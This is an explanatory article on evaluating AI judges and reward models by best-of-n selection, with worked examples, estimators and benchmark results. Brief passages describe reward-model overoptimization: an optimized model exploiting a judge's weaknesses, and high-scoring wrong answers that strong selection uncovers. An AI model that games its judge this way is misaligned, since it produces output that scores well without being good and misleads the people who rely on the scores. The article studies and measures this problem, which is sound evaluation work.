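# Testing AI judges by best-of-n selection: gains, overoptimization curves and what they predict about training

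## What best-of-n selection is and why it can test a judge cheaply

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares responses to a prompt. The judge and the source of the responses are both usually language models. Some judges grade benchmark answers, some choose which of several drafts a product's user sees, and some supply the scores from which a model in training learns. The usual way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with human ones. Another test is best-of-n selection, in which the judge picks the best of n responses to each prompt and researchers measure whether the picked responses get better as n grows.

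### The judge, the sampling model and the selection

A reward model is a judge that gives a response a single number. It learns to do so from preference data, which record the response people preferred when they saw two side by side. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a component that outputs one number. Training then fits those numbers to the comparisons. If r(x, A) is the number for response A to prompt x, the standard assumption is that

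P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The fit depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score on that prompt would leave it unchanged. The scores can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 5 on another.

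Another kind of judge is a verifier, which outputs the probability that a solution to, say, a maths problem is correct. A prompted language model can also serve as a judge without special training. It is instructed to give a response a mark from 0 to 100 or to pick the better of two responses. The number a judge gives a response is the judge score. Much of the literature calls it the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people care about.

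The sampling model is the language model that writes the candidate responses, also called the policy in papers on training. It picks each next word partly at random, so running it n times on one prompt normally gives n different responses. Best-of-n selection, also called reranking or rejection sampling, draws those n responses and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

To see whether the selection did any good, the tester needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. This is the reference measure (the gold reward, the true reward and the oracle are common synonyms). It may be whether the final answer is correct, whether a program passes its unit tests, or which response people prefer. Two quantities follow from it:

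selection gain = average quality of the selected response − average quality of one random response

recovery = selection gain ÷ the gain of a perfect selector on the same candidates

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) illustrates selection gain and recovery with four candidate responses to one prompt, whose quality scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425 and a perfect selector gets 0.90, so the largest possible gain is 0.1575. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, so its gain and recovery are both zero. A judge that ranks the 0.70 response first, the 0.90 response second and the other two in their correct order behind them gets five of the six pairs right. Its gain is still about −0.04, worse than a random pick on average, because its one error was to rank the 0.70 response above the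 best one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead uses the judge's scores to change the model. The model writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly scored responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. The most common algorithm in this setting has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its starting point, because a model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the judge without improving.

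The yardstick for that drift is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is the average, over responses the changed model writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become than under the original model. For best-of-n selection it has an exact value. Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the sampling model's responses to that prompt that score below it. Keeping the best of n makes a response at rank u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Over the responses kept, log u averages −1/n, and so

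KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. The formula assumes that the judge never gives two candidates the same score. Under that assumption, the value is the same for every judge, good or bad.

### Checking verdicts or checking results

Most validation of judges compares their verdicts with human labels. For example, in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, at least two people marked each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. The judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, matched their labels 92.67% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also assessed 54 judges by their agreement with human annotators.

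*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one correct response and three incorrect ones. A judge scores a point when it rates the correct response highest, so guessing earns 25%. This resembles best-of-4 selection, but the candidates are produced differently. The benchmark's builders collected responses from 20 models and some human writers, and for part of the set they instructed a model to insert subtle factual errors or wander off topic. In a selection test, one model writes all the candidates, with no guarantee that any of them is right or that they differ much. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to artificial errors because they do not resemble the mistakes a reward model meets in real use.

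Agreement with labels is the right check for a judge that ranks ten systems over thousands of questions. That use requires the judge's errors to average out, and high agreement is decent evidence that they will. Landesberg concedes this. Picking a response is more demanding because it depends on small differences among answers to a single prompt, which is where selection goes wrong in the four-candidate example.

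The alternative is to optimize against the judge and see whether people like the results. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) called this a natural way to evaluate an automatic metric in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and they did the optimizing with best-of-n selection. They noted that the method is simple but inefficient, and that it doesn't depend on the scale of the judge's scores, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the selected response unchanged.

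### Selecting responses and supplying rewards

The test directly measures whether a judge helps when it selects responses. A company that plans to draw eight answers to each question and show the user the highest-scoring one can run that procedure on its own prompts, with its own sampling model, and measure the gain. It only has to assume that the gain will be similar on the prompts users send later.

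A selection test gives indirect evidence about whether a judge will help when it supplies rewards in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats best-of-n selection and RL as two methods of optimizing against the same judge score, and training starts from the same model that the test samples from. In the first updates, the judge therefore scores much the same kind of response that it ranked in the test. If its scores do not track quality on those responses, the updates will push the model towards something other than quality.

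Best-of-n selection is a weaker guide to later training updates. It leaves the sampling model unchanged, so the judge scores only responses that model already produces. Training leads to new kinds of response, some of which would not appear in any candidate pool of reasonable size, and the judge has to score those too. The final RL models of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, compared with 5.2 for best-of-512.

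Frick and colleagues call the quality of the trained language model the "ultimate test" of a reward model. Landesberg's data all concern selection by a fixed judge, and Landesberg does not claim to have measured training. Malik and colleagues found their benchmark informative about both selection and training, but warn that its top-scoring reward model will not necessarily produce the best model after RL. So a judge that gains nothing in selection is a doubtful source of rewards, but a large gain does not guarantee that training on the judge's rewards will work well.

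### What the test costs

With 500 prompts and 64 candidates for each, the sampling model generates 32,000 responses once. Every judge can score the same responses because no judge alters the sampling model, so adding another judge to the comparison requires 32,000 scoring calls and no new responses. The same scores also give the gain at every n below 64.

Training allows much less sharing. Under PPO, the judge's scores change the model that produces the responses, so responses generated for one judge can't be reused for the next, and each judge needs a full run. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with RL took about 320 GPU-days. At that rate, ten judges would take 3,200 GPU-days, not counting evaluation of the resulting models. RL also has settings that need tuning, which takes more compute, whereas best-of-n selection has almost none.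 These settings make judges harder to compare, because a poor result after training may be due to the judge or the settings.

Frick and colleagues studied which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of the language model trained with it, and the expense limited them to nine reward models. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. This avoided generating new responses during training, so all nine reward models could share one pool of 128,000 responses (8,000 prompts with 16 responses each). Even so, each reward model had to score the pool and needed its own training run. The researchers then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

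The selection test spares people from marking the judge's individual verdicts, but something must still assess the responses. Where a program can do that, marking takes little effort, and the marks, like the responses, can be reused for every judge. For the selection part of their benchmark, Frick and colleagues took up to 500 prompts from each of several existing test sets in mathematics, coding and other fields, and drew 32 responses to each prompt. This gave up to 16,000 responses per test set for each sampling model, which they marked with the test sets' own checks. Where quality means human preference, people have to compare selected responses with random ones. With 500 prompts, that means 500 comparisons for each judge at each n of interest. A win rate near one half then has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test can easily miss a small gain.

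Judge calls are the cost that grows. The counts below are for 500 prompts.

| | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate, once for all judges | 32,000 | 512,000 |
| Calls per judge, scoring one response at a time | 32,000 | 512,000 |
| Calls per judge, comparing every pair | 1,008,000 | 261,888,000 |

Half a million calls may be manageable for a small reward model, which reads a response once and outputs a number. They are expensive for a large prompted language model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so best-of-n selection is not always a cheap test. Comparing every pair of responses is impractical at n = 1,024 and burdensome at 64.

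Scoring responses singly takes fewer calls than comparing every pair, but it can be less accurate. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark that tests prompted language models on selection and related tasks, reports that pairwise comparison shows promise in certain domains while single scoring does much worse. A knockout tournament uses pairwise comparison with far fewer calls. With 64 candidates it takes 63 comparisons per prompt, or 31,500 calls for the 500 prompts, about the same as single scoring. However, the winner may depend on the draw if the judge rates A above B, B above C and C above A.

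### Early uses

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Alongside RL, they tried what they described as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training": sample N summaries, score them and keep the best. They also used this method to test the scorers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model writing the summaries, they ran best-of-N up to N = 2,048 against three of their reward models and against ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. People then compared the selected summaries with the human-written ones. Quality peaked at a smaller N, and at a substantially lower level, when ROUGE selected the summaries than when any of the reward models did. This fits with ROUGE's poor agreement with human labellers, which was about 57% on comparisons between summaries from the models they started with and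 about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on human feedback.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used selection to improve a language model's answers to school arithmetic problems. They fine-tuned the model on 7,500 problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, marked every solution by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the marked solutions. For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With a large enough training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

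Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of solutions per problem, and found that accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 solutions and then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions with very high scores, which a longer search eventually finds. They chose 100 as their default because it gave most of the benefit with modest computation. Accuracy improved further when they took a vote among the final answers of the top-ranked solutions, using the top three to five of 100 candidates or about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting is a sensible defence if only a few wrong solutions get such high scores and they do not agree on the same wrong answer.

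*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) describes a system that searches the web and writes long answers with references. The system used best-of-n to improve its answers, with n = 4, 16 or 64 depending on the size of the model. The paper is also an early example of running selection and RL against the same reward model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the unselected answers of the 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model after RL. The comparison was uneven because best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computation per answer. Nakano and colleagues also noted that the reward model was trained mainly on answers from the model before RL and on selected answers, which may have made it more robust to selection than to RL.

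In 2022, Gao and colleagues used best-of-n selection to study how quality first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. They replaced the human labellers with a large fixed reward model, so reference scores cost almost nothing, and raised n as high as 60,000.

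## Choosing the prompts, the candidates and the measure of final quality

Before a judge scores anything, the tester has to choose the prompts, the model that will write the candidates and the measure of quality. The tester also needs candidates that differ in quality, because no judge can gain anything by choosing among equally good ones. Poor choices can make a weak judge look strong or hide the value of a good one.

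### The reference measure

The cheapest way to measure final quality is with a program that checks answers. JETTS, the benchmark from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, uses such programs for six of its eight test sets. A script compares final answers with known ones on two sets of maths problems, unit tests check the code on three sets of programming tasks, and another script checks whether responses obeyed exact instructions. These programs can still mark responses wrongly. A script may fail to find the answer in a correct solution, and Malik and colleagues considered this risk serious enough to verify every maths item in RewardBench 2 by hand. A solution can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, or pass tests that miss its bug.

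Human preference is the natural reference for a chat product, where most questions have no single right answer. It is also the most expensive, and people disagree and can prefer a fluent, confident answer to an accurate one. Comparing selected responses with random ones gives the selection gain but not the recovery, which also depends on how good the best candidate was. Finding the best candidate requires people to mark every response, which means 2,000 responses for 500 prompts at n = 4 and 32,000 at n = 64.

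A much larger reward model can replace the people, at one call per response. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the large reward model also produced the preference labels used to train the tested judges. Its scores were therefore correct by definition, and any gap between judge and reference was the judge's error. Outside such an experiment, a larger reward model only estimates what people want and makes its own mistakes.

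The last option is a stronger prompted judge. Landesberg used GPT-5.2 as the reference for two cheaper models. GPT-5-mini, at a seventh of the price, recovered 52% of the possible gain, while GPT-4.1-nano, at a thirty-fifth of the price, recovered 2%. This is a sensible way to test whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, but, as Landesberg points out, it measures agreement with a stronger model and not with people. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models assess each response independently and kept only the responses on which they agreed. This removes many of the errors that only one model makes, but not those that both make.

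All of these references mark responses, not the judge's verdicts. The distinction matters a great deal when people do the marking, because to mark verdicts they would have to label about a million pairs of candidates for 500 prompts at n = 64. A program can mark all the candidates, and those marks also settle every comparison between them, so the distinction hardly matters there.

A tester who can't mark every prompt can mark a sample and estimate the rest. Landesberg's main benchmark has 5,000 prompts, and the recovery over all of them was 21.0%. To test estimates from partial marking, Landesberg hid some of the reference scores, predicted the missing outcomes with a statistical model and corrected the predictions by their errors on the marked prompts. The estimate was 23.2% with a random 10% of prompts marked (95% interval 17.3% to 29.1%) and 20.0% with half of them marked (17.0% to 23.0%).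 In Landesberg's simulations, marking the prompts where the judge's top two scores were close was worse than choosing prompts at random. It raised the variance of the estimate by 20% when a quarter of the prompts were marked and doubled it when half were.

### Keeping the reference independent of the judge

Every reference makes errors, and some of them do no harm. Write each reference mark as the response's true quality plus an error. Then

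measured gain = true gain + (average error on selected responses − average error on random responses).

If the reference is too generous to every candidate by the same amount, the two averages are equal and the generosity cancels out. If its errors are random, they average out over enough prompts. Errors that correlate with the judge's choices remain however many prompts are used.

Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two answers, and longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. The true gain is zero, and a program that checks correctness would find a gain close to zero. But if the reference is a language model that gives the longer answer 5 extra points out of 100, the selected answers get those points every time and random answers get them half the time, so the measured gain is 2.5 points. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that language-model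 judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality, and their estimates ranked models more accurately once they took length into account.

In JETTS, one judge may have benefited from sharing preferences with the model that measured final quality. The judge, Prometheus-2 8x7B, is an open model whose training data came entirely from GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. When Prometheus-2 chose among ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B, its choices won 37.3% of these comparisons, against 26.8% for a random pick. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow exact instructions, its choices from the same model scored about 69%, against about 67% for a random pick. The two sets require different skills, and every other judge also gained more on AlpacaEval, so preferences inherited from GPT-4 can explain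 at most part of the difference in gains. A tester with only the AlpacaEval result couldn't tell how large that part was.

Landesberg's main benchmark raises a similar doubt. Its reference scores come from an earlier pipeline, and Landesberg does not say who or what assigned them. Landesberg and Narayan describe a benchmark with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and what look like the same five kinds of response. The reference scores in that benchmark come from gpt-5-2025-08-07, the version of GPT-5 that Landesberg later tested as the judge. Neither work states that the two benchmarks use the same scores. If they do, the recovery of 21.0% measures how far GPT-5 agrees with itself across rounds of scoring, and it is weak evidence about human preference.

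Random errors in the reference average out in the measured gain, but they lower the measured recovery, which is the judge's share of the possible gain. The perfect selector picks the candidate with the highest reference mark, and when the reference is noisy, that mark is often high partly by luck. The possible gain then looks larger than it is, so the judge's share of it looks smaller.

People can check a cheap reference on a small sample, which should include selected responses as well as ordinary ones. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a conversion from a cheap judge's scores to reference marks on responses from one model, then tested it on four other setups. The conversion held for three of them, but for the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful one, it overstated average quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were the same throughout, and only the kind of response had changed. Heavy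 selection also changes the kind of response, because it collects the responses the judge scores highest. A reference that people have checked only on random responses may therefore fail on the selected ones, which matter to the test.

### The candidates

The candidates should come from the model that will answer users, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). If the test is meant to inform training, they should instead come from the model that training will start from. Responses from one model are usually harder to rank than responses from several, because they share a style and often the same mistakes.

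JETTS draws all ten candidates for a prompt from one model. Nine are random samples, and one is greedy, meaning that the model takes the most likely next word at every step. JETTS measures how much a judge's choices improve on the greedy response, as a share of the improvement a perfect selector would achieve. Averaged over all test sets and sampling models, Skywork-Critic, a judge that compares responses in pairs, achieved 17.7% of that improvement in its 70-billion-parameter version and 3.9% in its 8-billion-parameter version. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the two versions are only 4 points apart in accuracy. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* attributes part of this discrepancy to the way RewardBench pairs responses from different models, where formatting and other stylistic differences can reveal which response is better. The two benchmarks also use different prompts,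 so the choice of candidates may not fully explain the discrepancy.

Using the greedy response as the baseline can reverse the verdict on a judge. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval+, the greedy response of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was correct 86.6% of the time, a random candidate 81.5% and the perfect selector's choice 93.9%. The 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge picked a correct candidate 84.2% of the time. It therefore recovered 21% of the possible gain over a random pick, but −33% of the possible gain over the greedy response. Both figures are correct. The first shows whether the judge can rank this model's samples at all, and the second whether it is worth generating and judging ten samples when one greedy response does better.

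Mixing in candidates of very different quality makes a judge look good. Landesberg's benchmark has four ordinary responses to each prompt, three from Llama-3.3-70B (two with one system prompt and one with another) and one from the larger Llama-405B. A fifth comes from the 70B model with instructions that make it answer badly. With the four ordinary responses, the judge's recovery was 21.0% and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all responses. When Landesberg added the bad ones, the same judge's recovery rose to 67.2% and its correlation to 0.82. Where it gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference on 98.2% of pairs that included a bad response and on 67.6% of pairs of ordinary ones.

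The earlier four candidates had qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge that scores them all the same recovers nothing. Adding a fifth response of quality 0.10, which the judge scores below the rest, lowers the average quality of a random pick from 0.7425 to 0.614. The judge still chooses at random among the other four, but its gain is now 0.1285 out of a possible 0.286. Its recovery is therefore 45%, although it can't tell any two of those four apart.

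Fresh draws from a single model may be even harder to choose among than Landesberg's four ordinary responses. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 43.6% of the possible gain on a sample of 500 prompts from the main benchmark, but only 2.2% in a pilot where it chose among four fresh draws from Llama-3.3-70B. The pilot had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2 as its reference, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, and Landesberg treats the result as preliminary. The drop is still a good reason to distrust a recovery figure from a mixed pool when the product will sample one model several times.

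The size of the sampling model also matters. On maths problems in JETTS, judges with about a tenth as many parameters as the sampling model picked responses that were worse on average than the greedy response, and judges did better as their relative size grew. On programming problems, relative size made no difference. A vendor's figure for a judge that selected among a small model's responses may not hold when the judge selects among a large model's.

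### Headroom

A perfect selector's gain is the most that any judge can achieve, and it can be close to nothing. Where answers are simply right or wrong, and the sampling model solves a prompt with probability p on each independent draw, at least one of n draws is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The headroom, which is the perfect selector's gain, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n − p.

With p = 0.5 and n = 4, at least one draw is right 93.75% of the time, while a random pick is right 50% of the time, so a perfect selector gains 43.75 points. With p = 0.98, a random pick is already right 98% of the time, so selection can gain at most 2 points however large n becomes. Very hard prompts also leave little to gain when n is small, but the possible gain grows with n.

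| Chance that one draw is right | Headroom at n = 4 (points) | Headroom at n = 64 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.8 | 70.6 |
| 0.10 | 24.4 | 89.9 |
| 0.50 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The sampling model's average accuracy isn't enough to calculate the headroom, because accuracy may vary widely between prompts. Suppose there are 500 prompts with four candidates each. All four are right on 200 prompts, all four are wrong on another 200, and two are right on the remaining 100. Average accuracy is 50%, the same as if every prompt had p = 0.5. But a perfect selector can beat chance only on the last 100 prompts, where it raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, so the headroom over the whole set is 10 percentage points.

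To check the headroom, the tester marks all the candidates. The headroom is the average contribution per prompt, where a prompt with k right candidates out of n contributes (n − k)/n if k is at least 1, and 0 if k is 0. Prompts whose candidates are all right or all wrong add nothing to the judge's gain or the perfect selector's, so if marking takes little effort, the tester can skip judging them to save calls. They still count in the average gain, because users will send prompts like them.

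JETTS includes test sets with a lot of headroom and test sets with very little. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, a random candidate from Llama-3.1-8B is right 22.0% of the time, and a perfect selector among its ten candidates would reach 53.5%. A judge could therefore gain more than 31 points, although on nearly half of the problems no candidate was right, so no judge could have helped. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is too easy for the bigger models. A random candidate from Qwen2.5-72B is right 95.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would reach 97.9%. Ten judges that scored its responses one at a time finished between 95.4% and 96.3%. That spread is about 12 of the 1,319 problems, and the standard error of each figure is about half a point, so the test can barely separate a good judge from a useless one. Recovery is even less reliable here because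 it divides a small, noisy gain by a small headroom.

On open-ended prompts, headroom is the average difference between the best candidate's mark and the mean mark, and it can be hard to distinguish from noise in the marks. Some prompts have no headroom. RewardBench 2, for example, includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If every candidate names one, a judge's preference for "red" over "green" does not affect quality. When headroom is small, the tester can look for harder prompts or draw more candidates. Raising the temperature will also spread the candidates out, but the results then apply to a sampling model that nobody plans to use.

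### The prompts and their domains

Prompts should resemble those that users will send, and the judge should not have seen them in training. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and language models, and checked the whole set for overlap with twenty widely used tests. A company with its own traffic can sample it at random.

The mix of tasks can determine which judge scores highest. The table shows four judges from 2025 on RewardBench 2. Random guessing scores 25% in every domain except the one for questions with several good answers, which has its own scoring rule.

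| Domain, with Malik and colleagues' scores (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | LMUnit (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Exact instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several good answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
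| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a small reward model, has the highest average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with a judging prompt, beats it by 12 points on maths and has the best maths score of the 21 leading judges that Malik and colleagues list, but the lowest scores on safety and on staying on topic. The average in this table would therefore mislead a team building a maths tutor, which should not choose the same judge as a team building a customer-service assistant.

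The same thing happens with actual selection. The next table shows how often, in JETTS, the response chosen from Llama-3.1-8B's ten candidates succeeded when judges compared them in pairs. Success means beating GPT-4 Turbo's response on AlpacaEval and passing the tests on MBPP+, a set of 378 short programming tasks.

| Who selects | AlpacaEval (%) | Gain | MBPP+ (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
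| Random pick | 26.8 | – | 55.2 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 40.5 | +13.7 | 56.9 | +1.7 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 39.9 | +13.1 | 52.4 | −2.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 37.9 | +11.1 | 62.7 | +7.5 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | 37.3 | +10.5 | 49.2 | −6.0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 34.2 | +7.4 | 59.0 | +3.8 |
| Perfect selector | 55.1 | +28.3 | 76.5 | +21.3 |

SFR-Judge 12B ranks second of the five judges on general instructions but fourth on code, where it does worse than a random pick. OffsetBias 8B rises from last on general instructions to second on code. Differences of two or three points on 378 tasks could be chance, but Skywork-Critic and Prometheus-2 differ by 51 tasks on code. The pattern extends beyond this sampling model. Across the benchmark, nearly all the judges helped most on instruction following, less on maths, and mostly did harm on code, compared with the greedy response. The benchmark's builders connect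 this with the emphasis on instruction following in the judges' training.

Results can differ even between datasets of the same kind, such as maths problems. Comparing candidates in pairs helped on GSM8K and MATH but not on CHAMP, a smaller set of competition problems, and the judges beat the greedy response on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval. On maths, the final answer can also be chosen without a judge, by taking the one that most of the candidates give. On the hardest MATH problems, a random response from Llama-3.1-70B was right 42.1% of the time, the best reward model's choice 50.0% and the majority answer 52.5%. On GSM8K, only two 70-billion-parameter judges improved substantially on the majority vote, and only for the weaker sampling models. A judge is worth using on problems of this kind only if it gains more than voting does.

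It is therefore best to compute the gain separately for each kind of prompt and weight the gains by how often users send each kind. If four fifths of the traffic resembles AlpacaEval, one fifth resembles MBPP+, and a point on either benchmark counts the same, SFR-Judge 70B is the best choice in the table above, with a weighted gain of 11.3 points against 10.3 for Skywork-Critic 70B. If the traffic is split evenly, Skywork-Critic 70B has the higher weighted gain, 9.3 points against 7.7. A product that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt can use a different judge for each.

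## Computing the gain for every n from one set of samples

The direct way to estimate the average quality of the judge's pick at each n is to run best-of-n selection many times for each n and average the results. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this as the naive approach, and it wastes responses. One run at n = 64 uses 64 responses to produce a single pick, and one run at every n from 1 to 64 uses 2,080.

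In an appendix to *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues gave a method for computing the gain for every n up to N from one set of N responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues computed their curves this way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the method in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with 128 prompts and 8,192 responses to each.

### The subset estimator

The procedure has five steps.

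1. Draw N responses to each prompt from the sampling model.
2. Score every response once with the judge, and measure its quality with the reference.
3. Sort the responses to each prompt by judge score, so that rank 1 has the lowest score and rank N the highest.
4. For each n from 1 to N, multiply the quality of the response at rank i by the weight C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), and add up the results over all the ranks.
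5. Average these sums over the prompts. The selection gain at n is this average minus the average at n = 1.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

The weight on the response at rank i is the share of all possible groups of n responses in which the judge picks that response. There are C(N, n) such groups, and in each one the judge keeps the response with the highest rank. It keeps the response at rank i only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) groups. The weight is therefore C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), and the weighted sum is the average quality of the judge's pick over every possible group. With N = 64 and n = 8 there are about 4.4 billion groups, but computing this average requires sorting the responses only once.

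The estimate is unbiased. If the N responses are independent draws from the same model, any n of them are too, so the pick from any group has the same expected quality as a real best-of-n pick. Averaging over groups doesn't change this expected value, even though the groups overlap.

The same weights give two other curves. Using judge scores instead of quality marks in step 4 gives the average judge score of the picks. Sorting by quality instead of judge score gives the perfect selector's curve, which is needed to calculate recovery.

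For large N the binomial coefficients are too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. The tester can avoid them by computing the weights from rank N down. The response at rank N has weight n/N, and the weight at rank i − 1 is the weight at rank i multiplied by (i − n)/(i − 1).

The assumptions fail in two situations. The first is when the responses in a pool do not all come from the same source. Each pool in JETTS holds nine random samples and one greedy response, so a random group of three contains the greedy response 30% of the time. The subset average would describe selection from this mixture, which no product uses. The second is when the judge compares responses in pairs and so gives no single score to sort by. A tester can rank the pool by the number of comparisons each response wins, but that ranking uses comparisons with all N responses. A product that draws only four responses would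 have fewer comparisons to rank them by, and may pick worse responses than the curve suggests.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses with judge scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8 and qualities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The judge ranks them correctly except that it puts the 0.6 response above the 0.9 one.

At n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The judge picks the 0.5 response from one of them, the 0.9 response from two and the 0.6 response from three, so the average quality is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.683. The table gives the same calculation for each n.

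| n | Weights on 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 | Judge score | Quality | Perfect selector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.50 | 0.550 | 0.550 | – |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 6.83 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 73% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 7.50 | 0.675 | 0.825 | 45% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 8.00 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 14% |

The judge score rises at every step, while quality peaks at n = 2. Adding a candidate to a group can never lower the group's highest score, so any judge whose scores vary will produce a rising curve, even one that scores at random. The rise is therefore not evidence that the judge is good.

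Quality falls because the judge makes one mistake, ranking the 0.6 response above the 0.9 response. The two seldom appear together in small groups, so the mistake rarely matters there. As n grows they appear together more often, and the weight on the 0.6 response rises from a quarter to one. The curve may fall on one prompt and rise on the next, so evaluating a judge requires averaging over hundreds of prompts.

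Some testers instead draw n responses from the pool at random with replacement, keep the one with the highest judge score and repeat. Gao and colleagues chose the subset estimator over this kind of resampling because it is more efficient and less noisy. Resampling is also biased, because the same response can be drawn more than once, so a group of four may hold only two or three different responses. In the example, it would give 0.55, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.67, and the decline would almost disappear.

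For the perfect selector, the bias is always downward. In the example, four draws with replacement miss the 0.9 response 32% of the time, so the perfect selector's average at n = 4 is 0.80 instead of 0.90. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), which compares several estimators of the expected best of n draws, credits Tang and colleagues (2020) with the proof that this type of estimate is too low on average and that the subset version is unbiased. It also notes that statisticians have long preferred biased estimators for some problems. A biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average if it is less noisy, and the shortcut probably is less noisy when n is close to N. But a test of whether quality falls under strong selection should not use an estimator that makes the selection weaker than the stated n implies.

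### Recovery, top-1 accuracy and win rate

The selection gain is in the units of the reference measure, such as points of accuracy, and it is the figure that matters when deciding whether more samples are worth the extra compute. Three other measures are useful alongside it.

Recovery at a given n is

recovery(n) = (Q(n) − Q(1)) / (Q*(n) − Q(1)),

where Q(n) is the average quality of the judge's picks and Q*(n) is the perfect selector's average. It suits comparisons between test sets with different amounts of headroom, since a gain of three points is poor when 30 were possible and excellent when four were. The tester should average the gain and the headroom over all prompts first and divide afterwards. Averaging the recovery of separate prompts can give nonsense. Take the example above at n = 4, with a gain of 0.05 out of 0.35, and a second prompt whose candidates have qualities of 0.81,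 0.81, 0.81 and 0.77. If the judge picks the 0.77 response there, its gain is −0.03 out of a possible 0.01, a recovery of −300%. The average of the two recoveries is −143%, while the ratio of the averages is about 6%. On prompts whose candidates are all equally good, recovery is zero divided by zero.

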